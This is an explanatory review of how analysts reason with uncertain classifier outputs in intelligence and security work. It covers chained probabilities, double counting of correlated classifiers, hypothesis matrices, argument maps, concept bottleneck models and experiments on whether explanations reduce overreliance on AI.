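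Chained inference is reasoning in which one uncertain conclusion serves as evidence for the next. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a vehicle a probability of 0.70 of being a missile launcher. The analyst judges that attack preparation has a probability of 0.8 if the vehicle is a launcher and 0.1 if it is anything else. If she treats the most likely result as certain, she reports 0.8. The correct calculation includes both possibilities:

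0.70 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.56 + 0.03 = 0.59

Of 100 such vehicles, about 70 are launchers, and 56 of those belong to units preparing an attack. Three of the other 30 vehicles also belong to such units, for a total of 59.

With *p* for the probability of a launcher, *a* for the probability of attack preparation if it is one, and *b* for the probability if it isn't, the general formula is

probability of attack preparation = pa + (1 − p)b

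The difference between *a* and *b* determines how much the identification matters. Here it is 0.7, so raising the probability that the vehicle is a launcher by 10 points raises the probability of the conclusion by 7. If *a* were 0.30 and *b* were 0.25, even certainty that the vehicle is a launcher would raise the conclusion's probability by only 1.5 points, and there would be little reason to order a second picture.

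Treating the most likely result as certain can also hide a threat. The earlier vehicle scored 0.55 for truck and 0.35 for launcher. An analyst who accepts "truck" as fact would report a 10% chance of attack preparation instead of the correct figure of about 35%.

The error from treating the most likely answer as certain can grow with each step. Suppose there is a 0.59 probability that a unit is preparing an attack, and the probability of an attack within a week is 0.5 if it is and 0.02 if it isn't. Treating the preparation as certain gives a 0.5 probability of an attack within a week, while using the 0.59 gives about 0.30.

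The formula assumes that the classifier's score provides no evidence about an attack beyond its evidence about the vehicle. Camouflage can break this assumption. A unit about to attack may cover its launchers with nets, which lower the launcher score just when an attack is more likely. The analyst then needs to treat the nets as separate evidence of an attack.

### Experiments on chained inference

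Psychologists studied this kind of error in the early 1970s, for example in *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973). In an overview of a journal issue on the subject, Schum (1973) described many important inference tasks as hierarchical, with each event a link in an often long chain from observations to the main hypotheses.

*The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (Johnson, 1974) distinguishes two shortcuts. A person using the "as if" strategy treats a report as perfectly reliable, which gives 0.8 in the launcher example. A person using the "best guess" strategy focuses on the most likely possibility and tends to ignore what the others imply, though she may lower her estimate somewhat because the source is unreliable.

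Johnson tested 22 American soldiers who had just trained as image interpreters. Each problem described two urns, for example one with 90 red balls and 10 blue, and another with the colours reversed. An agent who lied at a stated rate reported the colours of balls drawn from one of the urns. The soldiers judged which urn the balls had more likely come from and gave the odds in its favour.

If an agent who is right 70% of the time reports one red ball, the probability of that report is

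mostly red urn: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

mostly blue urn: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34

The correct odds are therefore about 1.9 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for a truthful agent. But 20 of the 21 soldiers whose answers Johnson analysed said they multiplied by the agent's reliability, which gives 6.3 to 1.

Overall, the soldiers' odds were too cautious, partly because they underestimated how quickly evidence from several balls accumulates. With a truthful agent and five red balls, the correct odds are 59,049 to 1, while their rule gives 45 to 1. But they didn't lower their odds enough as the agents became less reliable. With the least reliable agent, who was right 60% of the time, their odds were generally too high.

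An analyst who discounted a classifier's result in the same way would start from odds of 4 to 1 for attack preparation, multiply them by 0.70 and get 2.8 to 1. That is a probability of about 0.74, still well above 0.59.

*Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis* (Johnson and Halpin, 1974) describes an experiment closer to military work. Eighteen enlisted men solved 24 problems in which they estimated what type of division an unidentified unit was. The information they received was about the division itself, one of its battalions, or a company within a battalion. The more steps between the information and the division, the more extreme the men's estimates were relative to the correct ones.

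The experiments tested small groups of soldiers who worked with printed probabilities and did not use a classifier. The results give good reason to expect similar errors from today's analysts, but they can't show how large those errors would be.

Johnson and Halpin proposed that people should judge each piece of evidence and a computer should combine the judgements. They tried this in an experiment and pilot study with over 20 intelligence officers, who read 50 messages about a foreign unit on manoeuvres near a border and estimated whether it would attack, defend or withdraw. Compared with unaided officers, those with the computer aid gave a higher probability to what the unit actually did and identified it earlier. But the experimenters had supplied the probabilities for the intermediate steps, so the aided officers may have benefited from information that the others lacked. Most officers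 expected such a system to speed up their work, but not to make it more accurate.

An interface could apply the same division of labour to the launcher. The analyst would enter the two conditional probabilities, and the interface would combine them with the classifier's 0.70. Since the analyst's two inputs are judgements, the interface should accept ranges. If she enters 0.6 to 0.9 for a launcher and 0.05 to 0.2 for anything else, the result is between 0.44 and 0.69, and displaying only "0.59" would suggest more precision than her estimates have.

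### Counting the same evidence twice

An assessment often draws on several classifiers, and their agreement is weaker confirmation if they tend to make the same mistakes. An analyst who treats two outputs as separate evidence when they partly repeat each other is double counting.

Suppose one vehicle in ten at a site is a launcher. Two classifiers each flag 80% of launchers and 10% of other vehicles. After one flag, the chance that the vehicle is a launcher is 47%. The effect of a second flag depends on how the classifiers' results are related:

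| Relation between the classifiers | Both flag a launcher | Both flag another vehicle | Chance of a launcher after two flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results unrelated, given the type of vehicle | 64% | 1% | 88% |
| Results partly shared | 75% | 7% | 54% |
| Second always repeats the first | 80% | 10% | 47% |

Two classifiers trained on the same collection, or applied to the same picture, are unlikely to belong in the top row. A shadow that looks like a launch tube may mislead both classifiers. Double counting can also happen when one program uses another's output, for example when a warning system counts the launchers that an image classifier has labelled. The analyst then sees an attack warning and a launcher label that both depend on the same picture. She can also check the label by looking at the picture herself, but that check isn't fully independent either.

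Developers can measure the overlap by running both classifiers on the same labelled items and counting how often they flag an item together. They should also count how often the two disagree. In the middle row, a vehicle flagged by only one classifier has a 16% chance of being a launcher, still above the site's 10% base rate. *A Problem in Cascaded Inference* (Schum and Kelly, 1973) gives formulas for the combined weight of confirming or conflicting reports from several unreliable sources, including sensors.

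Telling analysts about the overlap may not be enough. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people using a structured technique tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. This tendency grew stronger when the redundancy was made more obvious. It therefore seems safer for the software to combine overlapping outputs into one entry than to list them separately with a warning.

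### Fields to read and fields to fill in

Structured input is evidence laid out in fixed fields. The analyst reads some fields, such as features a program has detected in a picture or names it has picked out of a report, so that she can check a result part by part. She fills in others, such as a source rating, a probability or a list of alternative explanations, so that she has to record judgements she might otherwise leave unstated.

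Useful fields to show for a classifier's result would be the corrected probability, the classifier's version and an identifier for the picture, which would let software find other entries based on the same evidence. The analyst would fill in what the result implies for the larger question and what else could explain the result.

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, tested a tool with both kinds of field. Thirty German soldiers on a master's course in intelligence took part, and 29 were included in the analysis. They received 50 news articles about the 2017 sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, Syria, and had 30 minutes to answer questions about the attack, citing a source for every answer. In the last five minutes, they also rated the probability of several statements on a five-point scale and their confidence on a separate three-point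 scale.

Fourteen of the soldiers had an AI search that answered questions directly, automatic summaries, and tags for people, places, organisations and times. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search and the opening words of each paragraph. Nitzl and colleagues scored both groups against the answers of seven experienced analysts, who had no AI functions and no time limit.

The group with AI scored more than six and a half points higher on average, and its probability ratings were closer to the experts' ratings. The clearest gains were on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people were injured. The groups did not differ significantly on questions that needed longer arguments. The group with AI was no more confident than the group without it.

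The search also answered two trick questions incorrectly. One asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the sarin attack, and the correct answer was "none". Nitzl and colleagues explain that the language model behind the search always finds some passage that could answer the question. A program that fills in fields for an analyst can have the same fault, so every field needs a way to record that the source contains no answer.

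The tags, the part of the tool most like a classifier, had the least visible benefit. Three participants had planned to use them to find relevant articles but gave up because of errors such as people labelled as places. Others overlooked the coloured tags among the other functions. Participants rated the summaries 4.2 out of 5 for military analysis, while their rating of the tags was not significantly above the midpoint.

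The group with AI had all three functions at once, so the experiment can't show which one raised the scores. It also measured success by agreement with seven experts about an event whose cause governments disputed. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that AI can save time because the experts took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average and the participants only 30 minutes. That comparison is weak, since the participants had to stop after 30 minutes and did progressively worse on the later questions.

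### A matrix of evidence against hypotheses

The best-known form for analysts to fill in is the matrix used in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer sets out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 2022; first published in 1999). The analyst lists every plausible explanation in the columns and the evidence in the rows. She then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation and adds up the inconsistencies. The explanation with the lowest total counts as the most likely.

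In this invented example, "inconsistent" adds 1 and "very inconsistent" adds 2:

| Evidence | Attack preparation | Exercise | Routine transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: launcher, 0.70 | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Fuel lorries beside the vehicle | Consistent | Consistent | Neutral |
| Half the unit is on leave | Very inconsistent | Inconsistent | Neutral |
| Inconsistency score | 2 | 1 | 1 |

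The first row shows why the method is appealing. An analyst who thinks of a launcher as a sign of attack has to notice that a launcher is equally consistent with an exercise.

But the matrix also makes it easy to lose the uncertainty in the result. In the usual software, the analyst rates each row's credibility as high, medium or low, and the program converts the ratings into numbers. Launcher scores of 0.70 and 0.55 could both become "medium". The matrix also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. If the analyst adds a row for a second classifier that processed the same picture, routine transport rises to 2 and the exercise becomes the only leading explanation, although she has learned almost nothing new.

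Karvetski and Mandel also point out that the method leaves "consistency" undefined. One analyst might take it to mean the probability of attack preparation given a launcher, which is 0.8 in the opening example. Another might take it to mean the probability of a launcher given attack preparation, which is 0.56 / 0.59, or 95%. A third might judge how well the two seem to go together, and all three would be following the instructions.

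Karvetski and Mandel tested the matrix with 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. Participants first said what probabilities they took words such as "likely" and ratings of informants' reliability and credibility to mean. They then read six cases about suspects in gang investigations, with evidence from a criminal record, described in such words, and from two informants rated in this way. The researchers could therefore compare each person's conclusions with that person's own reading of the evidence.

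The matrix gave no advantage on any of several tests of consistent reasoning. People in both groups tended to give two opposite hypotheses probabilities that added up to more than 1, judged cases with the same structure differently, and revised their views too little in response to the evidence.

People using the matrix also treated uninformative evidence as if it favoured one side. They tended to rate a report that a claim has a 50% chance of being true as more consistent with the claim than with its opposite, although it supports both equally. A row headed "launcher, 0.50" could mislead an analyst in the same way.

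Earlier studies summarised by Karvetski and Mandel cast doubt on supporters' argument that such techniques almost certainly do no harm and probably help. In one study, intelligence analysts told to use the matrix gave less coherent probabilities than analysts without it, were marginally less accurate, and were less likely to use relevant base rates. In another, people's probabilities became less coherent after they used the matrix, and averages of several people's estimates became less accurate.

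Karvetski and Mandel took part in several of these studies, so tests by other groups would be valuable. Their 2020 experiment measured coherence rather than accuracy because its cases had no correct answers. It also didn't test whether a matrix helps a supervisor see what an analyst considered. A matrix may be worth keeping as a record for that purpose, but its scores shouldn't determine the conclusion.

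A simpler aid may improve the probabilities more. In an experiment by Mandel, analysts judged the probabilities of two alternatives in each of eight problems and then chose between them. Only 53% always chose the alternative they had rated more probable. After brief training with diagrams that break a group of cases into counts, like the 100 vehicles above, 83% did.

### Maps of claims, sources and objections

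An argument map records how a conclusion depends on other claims. Each claim has its own entry, and links show which entries support it and which count against it. Part of the assessment of the launcher might look like this:

- Claim: the unit is preparing an attack.
  - Support: there is a launcher at the site.
    - Source: picture 14, which two classifiers labelled "launcher".
    - Objection: the unit has used decoys before.
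  - Objection: half the unit is on leave.

The map keeps the objection about decoys next to the identification, the step that the objection weakens. In a matrix, the same objection might become a separate row with no visible connection to the classifier's result. Listing both classifiers under picture 14 also shows their common origin, though the experiment with correlated clues suggests that some analysts would still count them twice.

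A map records the structure of the reasoning but doesn't calculate how strong the conclusion is. An analyst can draw the map above correctly and still report 0.8. Designers could fix this by attaching probabilities to the links and combining them as Johnson and Halpin did, but the map would then need many more numbers, and most of them would be guesses.

Toniolo and colleagues have had experts evaluate argument maps for intelligence analysis, but expert opinion alone can't show whether maps make conclusions more accurate.

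### Features the analyst can correct

A concept bottleneck model classifies an item in two stages. It first detects named features, called concepts, in the item, then calculates the category from those concepts alone. The analyst can see the detected concepts, correct any that are wrong and get a new result.

For example, a classifier for launchers might use three concepts, each with a value from −1 (absent) to +1 (present). It multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The weights and values here are invented:

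| Concept | Weight | Detected value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch tube | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Stabilising legs | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Open cargo bed | −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The sum is −0.2, which gives a launcher probability of 0.45. If the analyst sees a launch tube under a net and switches that concept to present, its value becomes +1, the sum rises to 1.9, and the probability rises to 0.87.

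A switch of this kind can repeat the error from the start of the chain, because the analyst may be only 60% sure that she sees a tube. The probability is 0.87 with the tube set to present and 0.25 with it set to absent. Weighting the two results by her confidence gives 0.6 × 0.87 + 0.4 × 0.25, or about 0.62, whereas a two-position switch set to present would display 0.87.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested such models in two studies with a total of 705 people. In one, participants classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, they identified sparrows from two species by features such as a striped chest. Each person classified ten items under one of four conditions and was not told whether their answers were right. In the conditions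 with AI support, the model labelled eight of the ten items correctly.

| Condition | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and six concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Concepts clearly helped compared with no support, but their advantage over a plain label was small and not statistically significant in either study. The best teams were only slightly more accurate than the model alone, which was right 80% of the time.

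The results for items the model got wrong are more relevant to overreliance. Each item had two possible answers, so anyone who got one of these items wrong gave the same answer as the model. For emails, people who saw only the label accepted 45% of the model's errors, and people who also saw fixed concepts accepted 32%. This reduction is useful, but it only just reached statistical significance, and each participant saw only two errors. For sparrows, acceptance of the model's errors did not differ significantly between conditions.

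People were more likely to change wrongly detected concepts than correctly detected ones (22% versus 9% for emails, and 33% versus 5% for sparrows). But changes were associated with higher accuracy only for sparrows, where people were right on 88% of the items on which they changed a concept and 79% of the others. This may be because whether an email applies time pressure is more a matter of opinion than whether a sparrow has a striped chest.

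About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, accuracy for sparrows rose to 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone. This comparison probably overstates the design's benefit, because people who try the controls may also be more careful in general. Bogani and colleagues doubt that carefulness explains the whole difference, since excluding such people made no difference for emails.

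The sparrow study also excluded 38% of its participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and the group without support lost far more people than the other groups. Its comparison of people with and without support is therefore less reliable than the one for emails.

Bogani and colleagues used only sparrow pictures in which all six features were clearly visible, and they checked the features by hand. The choice of pictures matters more in threat work, because an opponent who hides a launch tube makes the most important concept hard for both the model and the analyst to judge. The two tasks also had only two categories each. A classifier with many kinds of vehicle would probably need more than six concepts, which would take longer to check.

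### When the extra fields are worth filling in

A matrix with 12 pieces of evidence and four hypotheses needs 48 consistency ratings. Rating each piece of evidence for credibility and relevance adds 24 more. At 20 seconds per rating, that takes 24 minutes, which is reasonable for an assessment that may lead to military action. Doing the same for all 585 flags in the screening example would take 234 hours. A form for single flags should therefore have very few fields, and most of them should be read-only.

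Besides taking time, a form with many compulsory fields encourages people to enter something just to finish it, and the next reader can't tell a considered "medium" from a hurried one. Software that turns such ratings into a score makes them look even more exact. Allowing "don't know" as an answer and showing how the conclusion changes when a doubtful rating changes would reduce this problem.

Fixed fields also leave out evidence that nobody expected. An analyst may notice that the tyre tracks behind a vehicle are too shallow for a loaded launcher, which suggests a decoy, but none of the three concepts in the example covers tracks. If she can only switch concepts on and off, she has to enter something false about the launch tube to get the right result. She needs a separate way to reject the label and a free-text field for the reason. That text should stay with the result in the next assessment,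 or someone may use the vehicle as evidence of an attack.

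## Adding explanations and evidence to the result

An analyst might reject the label "missile launcher" because she can see that the vehicle's tracks are too shallow. The label and its score give her no such evidence to examine, so many interfaces add an explanation of the result. Whether it helps her catch an error depends on what it lets her check.

### Four kinds of explanation

| Kind | Example for one vehicle | What the analyst can check | What stays open |
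|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Length +0.1, tube shape +0.3 | Whether the features are present and should matter | Whether the vehicle is a launcher |
| Highlighted region | A heat map over the rear of the vehicle | Whether there is anything relevant in that area | What the classifier made of it, and what lies outside it |
| Written reasons | "The vehicle has a launch tube and stabilising legs" | Whether each statement is true | Whether the statements had any influence on the score |
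| Source evidence | A sharper picture from the day before | The label itself | Whether the source is reliable and fairly chosen |

Feature weights and highlighted regions describe how the classifier reached its score, while source evidence describes the vehicle. Written reasons can describe either, and it is often hard to tell which.

A common way to calculate feature weights is SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score. Suppose a classifier gives the average email a score of 0.20 for being malicious. The score is 0.40 if the classifier knows only that the email contains a link, 0.30 if it knows only that the wording is urgent, and 0.80 if it knows both. The weights are then

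link: [(0.40 − 0.20) + (0.80 − 0.30)] / 2 = 0.35

urgent wording: [(0.30 − 0.20) + (0.80 − 0.40)] / 2 = 0.25

The link and the urgent wording together account for the whole difference between 0.80 and 0.20. But a manager's emailed request to sign a form by noon also has both features, and would get the same score and weights. An analyst can confirm that both features are present and still not know whether the email is malicious.

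An analyst can also disagree that a feature matters. Baber, McCormick and Apperley, in *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis*, treat explanation as a process of reaching agreement on features and their relevance, which depends on what both sides know. For example, an analyst who knows that the finance office sends urgent links every Friday can discount the urgency and the link, which a newcomer can't do.

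Heat maps that highlight regions of an image have a similar limit. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, says in a guide that users find these maps intuitive, but that aligning people's understanding of a system with its actual performance is a challenge. A heat map over the rear of a vehicle would look much the same whether the label was "launcher" or "crane".

*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) lists the explanations that eight methods would give for one network security log entry, a failed login under the invalid user name "admin". All eight pick out some combination of the failed login, the user name and the sender's address, which the analyst can already read in the entry. Rastogi and colleagues prefer an explanation that adds three facts the analyst can look up: the same address tried to log in to several machines, "admin" is not a valid user on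 that machine, and the pattern matches a reported attack campaign.

### When checking costs less than doing the task again

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an output against the benefit. A person can accept the output, do the task alone, or use the explanation to verify the output. If verifying takes about as much effort as the task itself, the explanation gives her no new reason to check.

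A simplified calculation makes the condition more exact. Suppose the classifier is right with probability *q*, doing the task afresh takes time *d*, and checking the explanation takes time *k*. If the check fails, the analyst has to do the task after all. Her average time is then

doing the task afresh: d

checking the explanation: k + (1 − q)d

Checking the classifier's explanation is quicker on average than doing the task unaided only if k < qd, where k is the time it takes to check the explanation, q is the probability that the classifier is right, and d is the time the task takes unaided. If the classifier is right 80% of the time and the task takes 60 seconds, the check must take less than 48 seconds. With a 10-second check, the average is 22 seconds per case, which includes the time analysts spend doing the task themselves in the 20% of cases where the classifier is wrong.

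Accepting the output unchecked takes no time, so analysts may still not read an explanation that is quick to check. If every check catches the error, 22 seconds of checking prevents 0.2 errors on average, which is worthwhile for someone who would spend at least 110 seconds to avoid one error. Without the explanation, that threshold is 300 seconds. The explanation therefore reduces overreliance only among people who would spend between 110 and 300 seconds to avoid an error. People who would spend less still accept the output unchecked. Anyone who would spend more would have done the task afresh anyway, so the explanation saves them an average of 38 seconds but doesn't change how many errors they accept.

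Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone found it in pilot tests (83.5%). Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the path to the exit highlighted on the maze.

In the first study, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no notable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The researchers had expected an effect at 25 by 25 too, so the task may have to be quite hard before an explanation reduces overreliance.

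Other studies varied how hard the explanation was to check. Some participants got the path in words ("left, up, right") and had to trace it themselves. Others saw highlights that stopped or changed colour where the path crossed a wall. Overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check. It also fell when participants earned more for correct answers, as expected if people weigh the effort of checking against the reward.

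In the maze studies, every wrong suggestion came with a path that went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could prove the suggestion wrong. A classifier that mistakes a crane for a launcher rarely produces such conclusive evidence of its error. The studies are good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make errors easier to detect, but they can't show that a particular explanation of a threat score does this.

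Fok and Weld (2023) reached a similar view by reviewing earlier experiments for *In Search of Verifiability*. Their table has 29 entries, each for one decision task. In 24 of them, the explanation didn't let people verify the AI's answer. People with explanations outperformed both the AI and unaided people in only three of those 24, and in those three, people who had the AI's help without explanations did too. In the other five, which include the mazes, the explanation did allow verification, and people with explanations outperformed both every time. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when they already knew the results, and they might have judged some borderline cases differently if they hadn't.

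They compare a useful explanation to the solution of a hard puzzle, which is slow to find but quick to check. However, while a valid path proves that a maze has a way out, an invalid path doesn't prove that the maze is unsolvable. Explanations are therefore likely to help least with false negatives, since no highlighted region can prove that a picture contains no launcher.

### When an explanation makes every output more convincing

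An explanation can also make people more likely to accept an output, whether it is right or wrong. Fok cites several experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation increased trust, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality.

This effect is easy to mistake for an improvement. Suppose a task has two possible answers, the classifier is right 90% of the time, and people accept a share *a* of its outputs regardless of whether they are right. Their accuracy is

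0.9a + 0.1(1 − a)

If people are equally likely to accept a classifier's output whether it is right or wrong, an explanation can raise accuracy just by making them agree more often. For example, with two possible labels and a classifier that is right 90% of the time, raising the acceptance rate from 70% to 95% raises the accuracy of people's final answers from 66% to 86%, even though they now accept 95% of the classifier's errors instead of 70%. If the classifier is right only 40% of the time, the same change lowers accuracy from 46% to 41%. A test that reports only overall accuracy therefore can't show whether an explanation helped people check the outputs or just made them agree more often.

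In *Sage Advice?*, a 2021 presentation from Sandia, Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues looked at errors separately. Two hundred people recruited online each judged 80 emails, half of them spam, with the help of a classifier's label. They saw the label either alone or with three or seven features, and a graph or table showed how important each feature was. The labels were right 50% of the time for one group and 88% for the other.

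Participants were no more accurate with features than without them, and it made no difference whether they saw a graph or a table. They took longer with the seven-feature table than with the label alone. When the classifier missed a spam email, they were more likely to accept its wrong label if it came with more features, especially in the 88% group.

This result is more surprising given how the researchers produced the errors. They took emails that the classifier had sorted correctly and reversed the labels, but left the features and weights unchanged, so a spam email labelled harmless still came with the weights that had led the classifier to call it spam. People may have responded more to the amount of information than to its content. When a real classifier makes a mistake, its weights usually support the wrong label, which could make the error even harder to notice.

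The finding about missed spam depends on few judgements per person, since participants in the 88% group saw only one such email with each of the five displays. A later paper from the same laboratory summarises the experiment as showing that the number of features did not significantly affect agreement. It is safer to conclude that the features did not help than that they reliably did harm.

### What working analysts opened and what they asked for

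*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues) reports what happened when Sandia researchers added feature weights to the software of a working security team. The 11 analysts decided whether alerts about suspicious files needed further action. A new display ranked the ten features that had most influenced the classifier's result, and the software recorded whether anyone opened the display.

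The classifier triggered 2,834 alerts over 36 days before the change and 43 days after it. Analysts promoted 17 of them for deeper investigation. They opened the older explanation for two of the nine events before the change and the new one for two of the eight after it. They agreed with the classifier in 15 of the 16 events for which it gave a definite label, but the study did not measure how many of those labels were right. It also did not examine whether analysts used explanations when they dismissed an alert.

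Part of the problem was that the display was inside a collapsed menu in a separate program, and some analysts missed the training day. But Nyre-Yu and colleagues also concluded that they had misjudged what the analysts' work involved. Analysts had the suspicious file itself and other data that were easier to use. The alerts that reached them were hard cases in which several detection tools often disagreed. Studying one tool's reasoning was rarely the quickest way to decide, so reading the weights added a task without replacing any part of the existing one.

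Three people who maintained the classifier were more interested, because their job includes finding out why it fails. All three wanted a measure of the classifier's confidence, which was missing. A list of ten features can also mislead if the classifier uses many more. The ten might together add 0.3 towards "malicious" while hundreds of features with smaller contributions outweigh them, so the list would appear to contradict the label.

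Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 people who work in security operations and interviewed 24. Participants were consistently willing to accept explained outputs, even from a less accurate system, if the explanation seemed relevant and had evidence behind it. This is a stated preference; the researchers did not count how many wrong outputs participants accepted. It is still worrying, because a persuasive explanation could lead analysts to accept a poor classifier's outputs.

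One interviewee reasoned that information that was 60% accurate would save time about 60% of the time, and that experience would teach analysts to recognise the other cases. This leaves out the consequences of the errors and assumes that analysts find out when they were wrong, which they often don't.

The interview findings on feature weights match Sandia's software records. Participants rarely mentioned using detailed feature graphs during live work. They wanted known malicious addresses, links to past incidents and recommended next steps. Senior staff wanted more technical detail than the staff who sort incoming alerts. These preferences are a good guide to what analysts will open, but a weaker one to which display will help them catch errors.

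### Selecting the evidence

In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) measured performance with a tool that selects which data about a network alert a person should look at. The tool showed evidence for and against each type of attack but did not recommend an answer. They trained it on simulated analysts' choices and tested it with 13 people, only one of whom had used intrusion-detection software before. Each person classified four alerts in each of three conditions.

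| | All features | Selected features | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts classified correctly | 65% | 87% | 65% |
| True positives | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| True negatives | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| False positives | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| False negatives | 85% | 92% | 62% |
| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |

People were faster and more accurate with the selected features. But each person saw only one false positive per condition, and those alerts account for seven of the 11 additional correct answers. All conditions included explanations, so the experiment supports showing less information but doesn't test whether adding explanations to a bare label helps.

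Results were poor when participants could switch between the selected features and the full set. On the harder alerts, the two views gave different or uncertain evidence, and most participants lacked the expertise to choose between them. Participants also always did this condition last, when they may have been tired. Experienced analysts might use the extra data better.

The study also shows why preference and performance need to be measured separately. Participants rated their trust in the explanations slightly higher when they saw all the features than when they saw the selection (5.23 against 4.95), although they made far more mistakes with all the features.

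### Comparing styles of explanation

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) compared four explanation styles in a study of 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant sorted 16 simulated alerts, four per style, into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. One style, the counterfactual explanation, stated what would have changed the result, for example that the alert would have had a lower priority if the sender's address had not been on a threat list. The combined style showed a confidence bar and let participants click once to see written reasons.

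| Style | Correct decisions | Average time | Workload (0–100) | Decisions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 | 19% |
| Combined | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 | 23% |

Counterfactuals took the most time and effort, but people made better decisions with them than with written reasons or a confidence bar. Some had sliders that let participants test the system's logic by changing a value and watching the result. The combined style did about as well with less effort. Written reasons were the fastest to use, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

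These results can't show how much any style reduced overreliance. Rajhans reports only overall accuracy, not accuracy on alerts the AI got wrong, and no group worked without an explanation or confidence display. With four alerts per style and 24 people, the difference between 71% and 82% is about ten answers. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, also describes the design recommendations as preliminary.

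### Separating source evidence from written reasons

Fact-checking is closer to document review. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online participants to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims, four of which it got wrong. Participants could open two source documents with one click on the same screen. One group also read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read why it was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

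| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty | No written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Written reasons did not significantly change how often participants accepted correct or wrong verdicts, but they reduced how often participants opened all the documents. The reasons quoted or summarised the documents, so participants may have found enough in them to decide. Participants also rated the reasons as more helpful than the bare restatement, but overreliance did not clearly fall.

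All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies of AI answers with links to outside websites, in which people clicked on sources between 10% and 28% of the time. Easy access probably explains much of the difference, though the tasks also differed.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people judge the AI. That is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the study can't show how much the documents reduced overreliance. Participants also gave up nothing by choosing "do more research", whereas an analyst would have to find time for it. The researchers left out the names of the sources, so some participants judged a document's credibility by whether it contained statistics.

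### What depends on the task

Showing feature weights has failed to improve individual decisions in many tasks, from predicting income to detecting spam, and working analysts rarely open them. The weights are still useful to the people who maintain a classifier. There is good but less direct support for showing evidence that lets analysts check the answer itself, since the clearest results come from studies of mazes and question answering. Concept bottleneck models fall between these two approaches, because users can check each feature but not always what it implies.

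Difficulty matters as well, since an analyst who can identify a vehicle at a glance needs no explanation.

The share of correct outputs also matters, which is a problem for threat screening. Suppose an insider-threat alert takes 30 minutes to investigate and 15% of alerts are correct. By the formula above, evidence supporting the alert saves time only if the analyst can check it in less than 4.5 minutes, because the check usually fails and she must then investigate anyway. Evidence of a harmless cause would help more often. For example, the analyst could take one minute to check a travel record showing that the employee was in Singapore, which could explain a week of night-time logins. An interface should therefore look for evidence against the alert as well as for it, as ContextBuddy does for each type of attack.

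### How a misleading explanation shows itself

Readers can't judge whether a result is correct by how fluently its explanation is written. Warren's team edited the written reasons to have a similar structure and length, and the reasons always supported the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Rajhans gave all written reasons the same sequence of observation, reasoning and conclusion.

Readers can see the faults when they compare the reasons with the source. One claim in Warren's study was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI correctly rated the claim false and cited a headline denying that a professor had said this. But when the AI explained its uncertainty, it cited that headline twice, first as contradicting the claim and then, by quoting only part of it, as supporting the claim. Anyone who reads the whole headline can see that the second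 use is wrong.

Rastogi and colleagues show three log entries and a short narrative that a better system might write about them, but the narrative contains two claims that the entries don't support. It begins with "brute-force access", an attack that tries many passwords, but the first entry records a single failed login. It also describes a technique that uses the Windows command shell, although the entries contain commands from Unix, a different family of operating systems. Suspicion may still be justified, since the later entries show someone gaining administrator rights and opening an outside connection. But an analyst who passed on the narrative without reading the entries would report an attack method that the entries don't support.

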